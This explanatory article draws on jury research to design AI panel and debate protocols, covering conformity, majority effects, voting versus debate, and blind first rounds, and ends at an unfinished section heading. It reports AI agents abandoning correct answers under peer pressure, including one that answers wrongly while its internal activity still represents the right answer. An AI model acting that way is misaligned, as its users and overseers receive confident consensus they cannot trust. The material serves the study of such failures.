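# Designing AI deliberation and debate protocols using findings from jury research

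## What juries and AI panels have in common, and what jury studies can show

Developers who want a more reliable answer from AI often put one question to several AI agents, which are language models set to work on a task. The agents read one another's replies and settle on a group answer. A trial jury works in much the same way, with twelve or fewer people hearing the same evidence, discussing it and returning one verdict. In both groups, members who are right can be outvoted or can give up the right answer before the vote. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied juries systematically since the 1950s, and a good part of their work bears on this problem.

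In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge whether pieces of code were correct. Each model first judged alone, then judged again after seeing the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each peer. On one program, a dissenting judge had found a real bug but switched sides after reading the other responses. It wrote: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." This explanation cites the majority verdict and includes no evidence from the code. The panel was now unanimous, but Shu confirmed that its verdict was wrong by running the program against a full set of tests.

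The judge that found the bug was in a correct minority, meaning the panel members who hold the right answer when most hold a wrong one. Its switch looks like conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of their reasons. Similar switches have occurred in other debates. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the models that only correct answers would be rewarded did not reliably help. All three models are small and far behind the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to more capable models.

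### Panel debate and judged debate

Shu's judges took part in a panel debate, a protocol in which several agents answer, see one another's answers, revise and then decide together. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that most later experiments copy. It opens with a blind round, in which each agent answers without seeing the others' answers. A program then pastes the other agents' replies into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This step repeats for a set number of rounds, and a majority vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

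In Du and colleagues' experiment, three copies of ChatGPT got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right after two rounds of debate, against 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. The researchers found the agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

In a judged debate, debaters argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or AI, decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that can do things people cannot check directly. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements to win the judge's decision in a zero-sum game. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper leaves the question of where that holds to experiments.

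One of their examples shows how a weak judge might settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range and point to the half whose total is false. The agents keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory terms, perfect play lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

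Judged debate resembles a courtroom, where opposing lawyers argue and someone else decides. Panel debate resembles a jury room, which is where most of the jury findings a designer might borrow come from.

### How researchers study juries

Courts rarely let anyone watch a jury deliberate, so researchers have mostly studied deliberation indirectly. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) identified 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. Of these, 136 used mock juries, in which research participants hear a simulated case and deliberate to a verdict. Another 40 drew on court records, 14 on surveys or interviews with former jurors, and 13 on field studies of real juries. Only 34 of the 206 examined features of the deliberation itself.

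The main advantage of mock juries is that researchers can stage the same trial many times, change a single detail and observe the effect. *Divining the jury* (Gans, 2013) describes a 1976 experiment in which three groups of students watched the same fifty-minute re-enactment of a rape trial, but each group heard the judge define "beyond reasonable doubt" differently. Students told that they must be "sure and certain" were much more likely to acquit than students told to ask whether their doubts were "substantial" or "fair". Real trials differ from one another in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of a phrase like that.

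Gans points out that even the best mock-jury simulations lack real evidence and real consequences. Most participants are students or people from the surrounding community, and Devine and colleagues found that the typical study gave them 30 minutes to reach a verdict. Before 1985, most studies had them read the case on paper. Someone with nothing at stake may drop a minority view sooner than a juror whose vote could send someone to prison. Mock-jury experiments can therefore show that a procedure changes what groups do, but they are a poor guide to how large the change would be in a real jury.

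The classic evidence from real cases concerns the first ballot, meaning the first vote a jury takes or the split of opinion it reveals. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago interviewed jurors from 225 trials, reconstructed the first ballots from the jurors' memories and compared them with the verdicts. The verdict matched the initial majority's position more than 90% of the time. This links the starting split to the outcome in trials with real stakes, but it does not show why the minority changed their votes. The record would look the same whether the majority had persuaded them, worn them down or been right from the start.

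Interviewing jurors after a trial at least lets researchers ask why they decided as they did. The Capital Jury Project, for example, aimed to interview four jurors from each of 20 or 30 death-penalty trials in every participating state. But memory is selective, and jurors who gave in under pressure have a motive to remember being convinced.

The Chicago researchers recorded five civil juries in Wichita, Kansas, with the permission of the judge and lawyers but without telling the jurors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Jury Project*, they wanted to check whether interviews gave an accurate account of the jury room. When the recordings came to light, the attorney general censured the project, a Senate committee held a hearing and state legislatures passed bans. Under federal law (*18 USC 1508*), anyone who records a deliberating jury can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year.

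Four decades later the Arizona Supreme Court made an exception, allowing researchers to videotape 50 real civil juries between 1998 and 2001 to evaluate a reform of jury procedure. This time the jurors knew they were being recorded, and 95% of them agreed to take part (American Bar Foundation, 2007). Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) analyzed the tapes in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*. In ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Diamond lists several common beliefs that the tapes contradicted, including that juries vote immediately and that the majority browbeats the rest. *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) found that the 50 juries struggled but reached a reasonable grasp of most of the law they had to apply, whereas mock-jury studies and post-trial surveys had long suggested that jurors barely understand the judge's legal instructions.

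Recordings of deliberations are the best available evidence of how real jurors treat one another, but very few exist. The recorded Arizona juries all heard civil cases, in a state where six of eight jurors can return a verdict, and they may have behaved better because they were being filmed. Only the research team may watch the tapes, so no one else can recheck the coding.

None of these methods solves the most serious problem for AI panel design, which is that in most trials nobody ever learns the right verdict. In *Jury Decision Making*, Bornstein and Greene (2011) call this the greatest difficulty in assessing juries. DNA evidence or a confession occasionally settles a case afterwards, but researchers usually have to use indirect measures. They test whether jurors understood their instructions (scores below 50% are not uncommon), whether verdicts follow the strength of the evidence (they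 mostly do), and whether the judge would have decided the same way (in roughly 75% to 80% of cases). Judges have biases of their own, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a verdict was accurate. Designers of AI panels most need to know how often correct minorities give way, but studies of real juries can almost never measure this, even though they can count how often minorities give way overall.

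### The Condorcet jury theorem

The oldest argument for trusting a majority avoids the difficulty by assuming that a right answer exists and working out how often a vote would find it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers and a group with an odd number of members. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and if the members err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For *n* members who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

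$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances of every outcome in which more than half the members are right. If seven members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

Procedure matters for the remaining 13% of questions. All seven members would be wrong on only about one question in 4,600, so when this ideal panel errs, at least one member almost always has the right answer, but a simple vote discards it.

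Both assumptions can fail. If members do worse than chance, as they may on a question with a tempting wrong answer, each added pair of members makes the majority less likely to be right. For AI panels, the independence assumption is more likely to fail. When members' errors are correlated, they tend to get the same questions wrong, so extra votes add little information. In the extreme case, where all seven members fail on the same questions, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one member alone.

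The theorem also doesn't account for discussion. Once members have read one another's answers, their errors are no longer independent, so the panel loses some of the benefit of having many members. However, hearing good reasons may make each member more accurate. Whether discussion helps overall depends on how members respond to one another, and people and language models respond differently.

### Where jurors and language models differ

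Jurors bring different experiences to the same evidence, but many AI panels consist of copies of one model, and even models from rival companies learn from overlapping text. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three copies of a single small model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) and found that the three debating copies amounted to roughly one independent opinion. The designer of an AI panel therefore has to add variety deliberately and then measure whether the panel has it.

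Agents also lack a lasting reputation. Jurors can spend days together and learn who is careful and who has relevant training, such as a nurse. An agent that starts afresh on each question knows nothing about its peers beyond what is in the prompt, so the designer decides whether any member has standing. This choice matters, since in experiments by Batra and colleagues a stated track record swayed all three models more than a professional title did. One familiar explanation for human conformity is that people want to protect friendships and save face. Agents conform even though they have no friendships or face to protect.

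A designer can control exactly what each member of an AI panel sees, which no court can do with jurors. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer to agents that had just answered correctly. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when that answer was replaced with the words "answer submitted". A court cannot make jurors forget an opinion they held five minutes earlier, so jury research does not cover this risk.

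Ni and Zou could also examine the models' internal activity. When asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent may follow its peers and answer Rome while its internal activity still represents Spain. Ni and Zou found such traces of the original premise in agents that had yielded, though the traces were faint in some models, and they caution that a represented premise is not a belief. Interviewers who ask former jurors whether they were really persuaded have no comparable evidence to check the answers against.

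Researchers can also rerun an AI panel's deliberation under different conditions, whereas a court usually tries a case once, with one jury. Shu gave 600 pieces of code to the same seven AI judges, then reran the discussion round with the peers' reasoning removed, with invented verdicts, and with no peers at all. Researchers can therefore measure how often a procedure rescues or loses a correct minority, on questions with known answers, before anyone relies on it.

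*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tests how far human findings carry over to AI groups by comparing the two directly. The human data came from 100 online groups that had discussed the Wason puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao rebuilt each group with agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gave each agent one participant's pre-discussion answer. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every person took part. Of those human groups, 51.1% reached full agreement. The agents reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

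The reasoning agents' agreement did not show that they were right. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, these agents still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Human groups that started with the same mix of opinions as the AI groups ended with far more disagreement, so a safeguard strong enough to protect a human minority may be too weak to protect an AI one.

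## Measuring how often the majority wins, and how often it is wrong

Before adding safeguards, a designer needs baseline figures for how often a panel's initial majority prevails and how often that majority is wrong. Jury research gives a good estimate of the first. Kalven and Zeisel found a rate above 90% from their interviews, and Devine and colleagues report about the same figure from a later field study by Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay (1995) and from numerous mock-jury experiments. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, pooled 29 studies of real and mock juries, with 2,303 deliberations that ended in a verdict. A statistical model based on little more than the first split of opinion classified 88.6% of those verdicts correctly.

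A first ballot doesn't always show what jurors thought before deliberating. In one set of mock juries that Devine and colleagues describe, 28% voted immediately and 35% waited until after extensive discussion. An AI panel's blind round gives a cleaner measure of initial opinions, because no agent has yet read another's answer.

Majorities may win so often partly because they have the evidence on their side. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues) studied 3,000 jurors in four metropolitan areas and found that stronger evidence against the defendant made a first vote of guilty more likely. Evidence that convinces ten jurors during the trial may well convince the other two during deliberation. In a 1984 experiment, researchers had two members of a mock jury's majority argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors' opinions then followed the number of arguments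 on each side rather than the number of jurors who had originally favored it. But another mock-jury study, with three charges to decide, found that what jurors said mattered most on the first charge, while the size of each faction seemed to matter more on later charges.

### From the first split to the verdict

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed the social decision scheme, a table that describes how a group turns individual opinions into a decision. Each row is a possible starting split, each column is a possible outcome, and each cell gives the probability of that outcome given that split. If the majority always won, every cell would be 0% or 100%, except in the row for a tie. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) describes another scheme, in which every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win.

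Devine and colleagues filled in such a table with results from about two dozen studies, most of them of mock juries. These are their figures for six-person juries that began with some disagreement:

| First split (guilty–not guilty) | Number of juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–1 | 164 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
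| 2–4 | 344 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |

The 90% figure covers a lot of variation. A majority of five for conviction failed to get its verdict 17% of the time, and a majority of four failed 55% of the time. Many of those failures were hung juries, which are much more common in the laboratory than in real trials. The data on twelve-person juries are thin, with only 17 starting at 10–2 for guilt. Devine and colleagues conclude that a twelve-person jury will probably convict if ten or more members initially favor guilt and probably acquit if seven or fewer do, and that the outcome is roughly a toss-up if eight or nine do.

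Edwards shows how far headcounts alone can go towards explaining these outcomes. In Edwards's model, one juror in each faction is wavering at any moment. If *k* of the *n* jurors currently favor guilt, each waverer chooses guilty with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k-1}{2n} + \frac{1}{4}$$

In each round of this model, one juror from each faction wavers. Each waverer's choice depends half on the size of the guilty faction, not counting that faction's own waverer, and half on a coin toss that represents personal factors. If both waverers choose guilty, the guilty faction gains a member. If both choose not guilty, it loses one, and otherwise the faction sizes stay the same. The process repeats until everyone agrees. In this model, a twelve-person jury that starts at 7–5 for guilt convicts 50.1% of the time, and one that starts at 10–2 convicts 96.3% of the time.

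The model's overall results are close to the pooled data, even though it doesn't include any arguments between jurors. It fits some individual rows less well. For six-person juries starting at 4–2, it predicts that 52.2% of verdicts will be convictions, but the figure in Devine and colleagues' table is 69.5%. A good fit also doesn't show that arguments are irrelevant, since larger factions may tend to have stronger cases.

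A decision scheme also lets a designer predict how a group will perform from what its members think individually. Multiply the chance of each starting split by the chance that it leads to a given outcome, then add the results:

$$P(G) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} P(k)\,P(G \mid k)$$

Here *P(G)* is the chance of a guilty verdict and *P(k)* is the chance that *k* jurors initially favor guilt. Edwards applies this formula to an insanity case in which 76% of jurors would convict under one legal test and 64% under another. The predicted conviction rates for twelve-person juries are 82.8% and 61.7%, so the gap between the two tests is 12 points for individuals and 21 points for juries.

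Kerr and colleagues reviewed fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 kinds of biased judgment, and found that group discussion sometimes amplified the bias and sometimes reduced it. Amplification was the most common result, but not by enough to be a general rule. A panel of several AI agents therefore may not cancel out a bias they share.

### When one side needs fewer votes

In the six-person table, four votes for acquittal lead to an acquittal much more often than four votes for conviction lead to a conviction. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr measured this difference across 12 studies in 1988. According to Devine and colleagues' summary, initial two-thirds majorities won 67% of the time when they favored conviction and 94% of the time when they favored acquittal. The success rate of majorities for conviction also varied far more across studies, from 0% to 100%. Researchers call the advantage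 for acquittal the leniency asymmetry. The standard of proof is a likely cause, because a juror arguing for acquittal needs only to establish a reasonable doubt, while one arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt.

Evidence from real juries is more mixed. Kalven and Zeisel found that half of their 10 evenly divided juries convicted, and Sandys and Dillehay found that 71% of their 24 evenly divided juries did, compared with 15% of the six-person juries in the table. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) examined 79 criminal trials in Indiana and found no leniency. Of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first vote, 75% convicted.

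Part of the disagreement is about how to count undecided jurors. Edwards explains that the Indiana researchers counted them as votes for acquittal because, in their view, an undecided juror has a reasonable doubt. Suppose six jurors vote guilty, two vote not guilty and four are undecided. The Indiana method records a 6–6 tie, which makes a conviction look severe. If the undecided jurors are instead divided equally, the count is 8–4 for guilt, and a conviction simply follows the majority.

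Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, reanalyzed three field studies after correcting for what they considered a coding bias. The leniency asymmetry reappeared but was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest that the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in the cases researchers choose for experiments. The standard of proof would matter less when the evidence is one-sided.

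An AI panel could have a similar asymmetry if its instructions gave one answer the benefit of the doubt. For example, a code-review panel might have to reject a program unless its members can answer every serious objection. An agent that found a bug could win by raising an objection that nobody could answer, even if outnumbered. That would help a dissenter like the one in Shu's experiment, who found a real bug and then gave in. It would also make it harder for a correct minority to defend sound code against a mistaken objection. A default like this makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

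Panels may also favor one answer without anyone intending it. A designer can check for this by comparing what happens after 4–2 splits in each direction. It is best to decide beforehand how to count agents that decline to answer, since the Indiana dispute shows how much that choice can affect the result.

### Four measures for an AI panel

Jury researchers usually label the rows of a decision scheme by verdict, because they don't know which verdict was right. On test questions with known answers, a designer can label the rows by the number of members who are right. For a seven-member panel answering two-choice questions, the rows for one, two and three right members are the correct minorities. The size of the opposing faction probably matters here too. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026),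 one agent made the final decision after reading its peers' views, and its accuracy fell as the number of adversaries among those peers grew.

Four measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- The share of split votes in which the minority is right. This uses only the blind-round answers and leaves out unanimous questions.
- The survival rate of correct minorities. Of the panels that start with a correct minority, this is the share in which at least one member still holds the right answer at the final vote.
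- The rate of wrong conversions. Of the members who were right in the blind round, this is the share who are wrong at the end.
- The net change in accuracy. This is the accuracy of the panel's final answers minus the accuracy of a simple majority vote on the blind-round answers.

In Shu's example, the dissenter's switch counts as a wrong conversion. The correct minority did not survive, since the panel ended up unanimous. The net change for that question is still zero, because a majority vote would also have been wrong. A designer who tracks only final accuracy would miss that the one member who had found the bug switched to the wrong answer.

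How often a minority is right depends on more than the agents' average accuracy. Both cases below have seven agents who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent on any given question. In the first case, every question is equally hard. In the second, each agent has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half.

| | All questions equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
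|---|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy of one agent | 70% | 70% |
| Questions with a split vote | 92% | 64% |
| Split votes in which the minority is right | 14% | 46% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote on all questions | 87% | 70% |

The figures come from the same binomial formula that gives Condorcet's result. When all questions are equally hard, only one, two or three of the seven agents are right on 12.6% of questions. The vote is split on 91.7% of questions, so the minority is right in about 14% of split votes (12.6 / 91.7). In the second case, correct minorities are almost nonexistent on the easy questions but appear on 59.3% of the hard ones, or 29.7% of all questions. The vote is split on 64.1% of questions, so the minority is right in about 46% of split votes (29.7 / 64.1).

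In the second case, a majority vote is no more accurate than one agent. The agents tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors are correlated across the whole test even though they answer independently. On the hard questions, the minority is right in about 60% of split votes. A designer should therefore calculate these measures separately for different kinds of question where possible.

The difference also determines whether helping dissenters is worthwhile. Suppose a discussion procedure lets 30% of correct minorities win but makes 5% of correct majorities lose. Per 1,000 questions in the first case, it would gain about 38 right answers and lose about 40, making it slightly worse than voting. In the second case, it would gain about 89 and lose about 17, for a net gain of about 72 right answers.

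Wrong conversions also lower accuracy more when the agents are good. If individual agents are right 70% of the time and discussion changes 10% of their right answers to wrong ones, it must correct more than 23% of their wrong answers to raise their average accuracy. If the agents are right 90% of the time, it must correct more than 90% of their wrong answers. Results from weak models may therefore make discussion look more useful than it would be for a strong model on the same questions.

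### Debate compared with a simple vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is the most direct test of whether discussion improves on a vote. Five copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning, likely continuations of a text, and human preferences between AI replies. Majority voting used the agents' first answers. In debate, the agents then discussed the questions for two, three or five rounds, and a vote usually settled the final answer.

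Choi and colleagues tried three forms of debate. In the decentralized form every agent saw every other agent's answer, and in the sparse form each saw only some of them. In the centralized form, one agent combined the answers in each round. These are the average scores across the seven benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
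| Decentralized debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralized debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralized debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average for both models, and longer debates generally did worse than short ones. Much of the gap for Qwen came from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, voting scored 99% and two rounds of decentralized debate scored 76%. Across the other five benchmarks, the debate was ahead by a little over one point for Qwen, but voting was still ahead by about one point for Llama.

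The arithmetic result conflicts with that of Du and colleagues, whose three ChatGPT agents scored 13 points higher with debate than with a vote. The two experiments used different models, prompts and problems, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks, and no form of debate beat voting on either. On school mathematics, voting scored 94.3%, the best decentralized debate 94.0% and the best centralized debate 83.3%. When they gave copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the agents scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of decentralized debate and 82.4% with a vote. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

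Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent looks at the replies, including its own, and adds one to each answer's weight for every reply that chose it.

Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 7 and the wrong answer a weight of 3, so it has a 70% chance of being right. It then reads five replies from agents with the same 70% chance. On average, 3.5 of those replies are right and 1.5 are wrong. The new weights average 10.5 and 4.5, which is still 70%. In a particular debate the agent might see five right replies and rise to 80%, or see only one and fall to 53%, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. In general, if the agent has total weight *A* and reads *N* replies,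 its expected chance of being right after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + N\,\bar{p}_{t-1}}{A+N}$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the agent's own chance before the round and $\bar{p}_{t-1}$ is the average chance among the agents whose replies it reads. If the two are equal, the expected chance doesn't change. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

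One of the two assumptions behind this result is that an agent is, on average, as good as those it reads. This holds when the agents are identical and all see one another's replies. In a mixed group, a weak agent would tend to improve and a strong one to get worse. Choi and colleagues extend the argument to mixed groups by tracking a group-wide measure instead of each agent's belief.

The more important assumption is that agents count replies and ignore the reasons in them, so a careful proof carries as much weight as a guess. The theorem therefore describes a panel governed entirely by conformity, and it can't show whether good arguments help. Choi and colleagues did find that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

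Discussion can make the panel's final vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because agents who adopt one another's answers lose the independence that makes a vote useful.

Choi and colleagues also estimated how much a panel could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer. In one version of the debate, a program with access to the answer key enforced this rule. Under it, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% after five rounds of decentralized debate, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate in the same test and 76.9% for a vote. The result probably overstates the value of protecting a correct minority, because the program also locked in lucky guesses. Still, it suggests that agents in ordinary debate abandon many correct answers.

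A real panel has no program that knows the answers, so Choi and colleagues tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, agents kept their answers if they matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both versions scored higher on average than ordinary debate, but in the decentralized tests neither matched the average score of a vote without discussion. They also don't help a correct minority, because they protect only answers that most agents already share.

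### When confidence rises above every starting point

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports behavior that simple models of conformity don't explain. Three agents each read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five diagnoses. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbor's, then answered again. The researchers ran 10 cases three times with each of three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b), for 90 discussions in total.

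In the standard models of opinion change, people move towards the average of the opinions around them. If three people start 50%, 55% and 60% confident in an answer, averaging cannot make any of them more than 60% confident. The AI agents often exceeded this limit. In one discussion among Llama agents about a case of COVID, confidence in the right diagnosis rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any agent had started. At least one agent exceeded the highest starting level by more than 10 percentage points in 77% of the Llama discussions, 23% of the Qwen discussions and 27% of the gpt-oss discussions.

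Pokharel and Dantu explain this by assuming that each agent has a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion whatever its neighbor says. If the anchor is more confident than the agent's first answer, further rounds can push the agent's confidence above every agent's starting level. Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from some discussions and used them to try to predict changes in others. The method worked moderately well for Llama, explaining 44% of the variation on average, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. It barely worked for Qwen and failed for gpt-oss. The researchers inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not look for them inside the models.

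This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' theorem that debate doesn't improve an agent's expected belief, because the theorem is about averages over many debates. It allows confidence to rise sharply in some of them, as in the example of the agent that goes from 70% to 80%. Pokharel and Dantu recorded the highest confidence that any agent reached in any later round, which will often exceed the starting level through chance alone. When they counted increases of just two points, all three models passed the limit in about 75% of discussions. Their results more strongly challenge the assumption that agents respond only to the number of replies on each side, since something else seems to affect how at least Llama revises its answers.

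The finding also doesn't show that discussion made the agents more accurate. Llama had by far the largest swings in confidence but settled on the right diagnosis in only 43% of discussions, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. Pokharel and Dantu point out that an anchor pulls an agent towards its prior belief whether or not that belief is right.

Confidence may be an even worse guide when many agents can see one another's answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a seven-agent experiment on misinformation in which adding connections between the agents made them agree sooner but raised their risk of being confidently wrong. Before using confidence to decide when to stop a discussion or whose answer to trust, a designer should test on questions with known answers whether confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong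 ones.

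## Recording first judgements and deciding when to reveal them

When a jury takes its first ballot, undecided jurors have to pick a side, everyone goes on record, and everyone learns how the vote is split. The designer of an AI panel can separate these steps by having each agent form a judgement in a blind round, storing it in a log, and hiding the tally until later. Each step affects a correct minority differently. Forming a judgement gives members a view to defend, recording it makes it harder to drop quietly, and revealing a 10–2 count lets the two see how isolated they are.

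### Voting first or talking first

In 1983 Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described two styles of deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then argue for the verdicts they chose. An evidence-driven jury talks through the testimony, tries to agree on what happened and votes late. More than a third of the mock juries they studied mixed the two styles.

Proskauer's *The Journey vs the Destination*, a law firm's summary of the research, links the verdict-driven style to juries that don't need unanimity, stop once they have enough votes and may pay less attention to minority arguments. This doesn't show that talking before voting is better for jurors in the minority, because the juries chose their own style, and whatever led them to it could also explain how they treated dissenters. The decision rule is one such influence. Another is trial length, since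 jurors tend to wait longer before voting in long cases. The starting split probably matters too. A jury that begins at 11–1 has little reason to put off a vote, and its lone dissenter would probably lose under either style.

Researchers have to assign the deliberation style to isolate its effect. In *Effects of two procedural factors on group decision-making*, Kameda (1989) assigned some six-person mock juries an "elemental" style, similar to the evidence-driven one, and others a "compound" style, similar to the verdict-driven one. The juries discussed two civil cases, one in which the plaintiff had to prove every legal criterion and one in which proving any one criterion was enough. The elemental juries found the defendant liable more often than the compound juries in the first case and less often in the second.

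Simple arithmetic can produce this reversal. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury, and six jurors see the evidence like this:

| Jurors | Careless? | Caused the injury? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes for yes** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **2 of 6** |

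Under majority rule, a jury that votes on each element finds both proved and holds the defendant liable. If the same jurors, with the same opinions, vote on the verdict instead, they clear the defendant. The opposite can happen when either of two faults would be enough for liability. Suppose two jurors see only the first fault, two see only the second, and two see neither. Each fault gets two votes out of six and fails, but four jurors would vote for liability.

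Kameda's juries talked as well as voted, so the arithmetic may explain only part of the result. Whether a jury needed a majority or unanimity had no significant effect on the verdicts, but it did affect how much members accepted the decision and changed their opinions.

The same choice can decide whether a correct minority wins on an AI panel. Suppose seven agents review a program that is acceptable only if it handles both ordinary and unusual inputs. Each agent is right about each part 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. If both parts are sound, an agent approves the program only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the agents who are right will often be outnumbered. These are the chances that the panel decides correctly:

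| State of the program | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on each part, then combine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both parts sound | 48% | 76% |
| One part sound | 96% | 89% |
| Neither part sound | 99.8% | 98% |

Voting on the parts lets many correct minorities prevail when the program is sound, but it reduces accuracy somewhat when the program is faulty. It can also overrule a correct majority. If two of seven agents find one real bug and two others find a different one, each bug is rejected 5–2, even though four agents know that the program is faulty.

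### Forming a view before the evidence is complete

A blind round protects a minority only if its members form good judgements, and people often settle on a view too early. In an experiment reported in the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 others a mock criminal case. All first watched a court video that warned jurors against hasty conclusions. As they read the case, they marked which side each piece of evidence favored, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win.

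Three-quarters of the students skewed their reading of new evidence towards the verdict they already favoured. Carlson and Russo then repeated the test with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. Of these, 85% distorted the evidence, and the distortion was about twice as large. It also grew with a juror's confidence. Carlson and Russo concluded that people should delay any overall judgement as long as possible, though they also cite unpublished evidence that people can avoid much of the bias once they know about it. Because the participants wrote down a leaning at each step, it's hard to say how much of the effect came from having a leaning and how much from recording it.

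Discussing a case too early causes a different problem. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarizes a 2018 experiment by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung, who let some mock juries talk between the plaintiff's case and the defense's. Overall, the rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that had this discussion and those that did not. The discussion helped whichever side had its strongest evidence still to come. Jurors seemed to treat the earlier evidence as already covered and pay more attention to what came later.

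Early leanings and early discussion therefore distort a case in different ways, but the remedy for both is to give members all the evidence before they judge or talk. This is easy when agents answer an exam question, because the whole question is in the prompt. It is harder when they search for documents or run tests as they go. A designer could have such agents take notes on each source without stating a conclusion, then hold the blind round once they have gathered all the evidence.

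### Keeping the judgement in view

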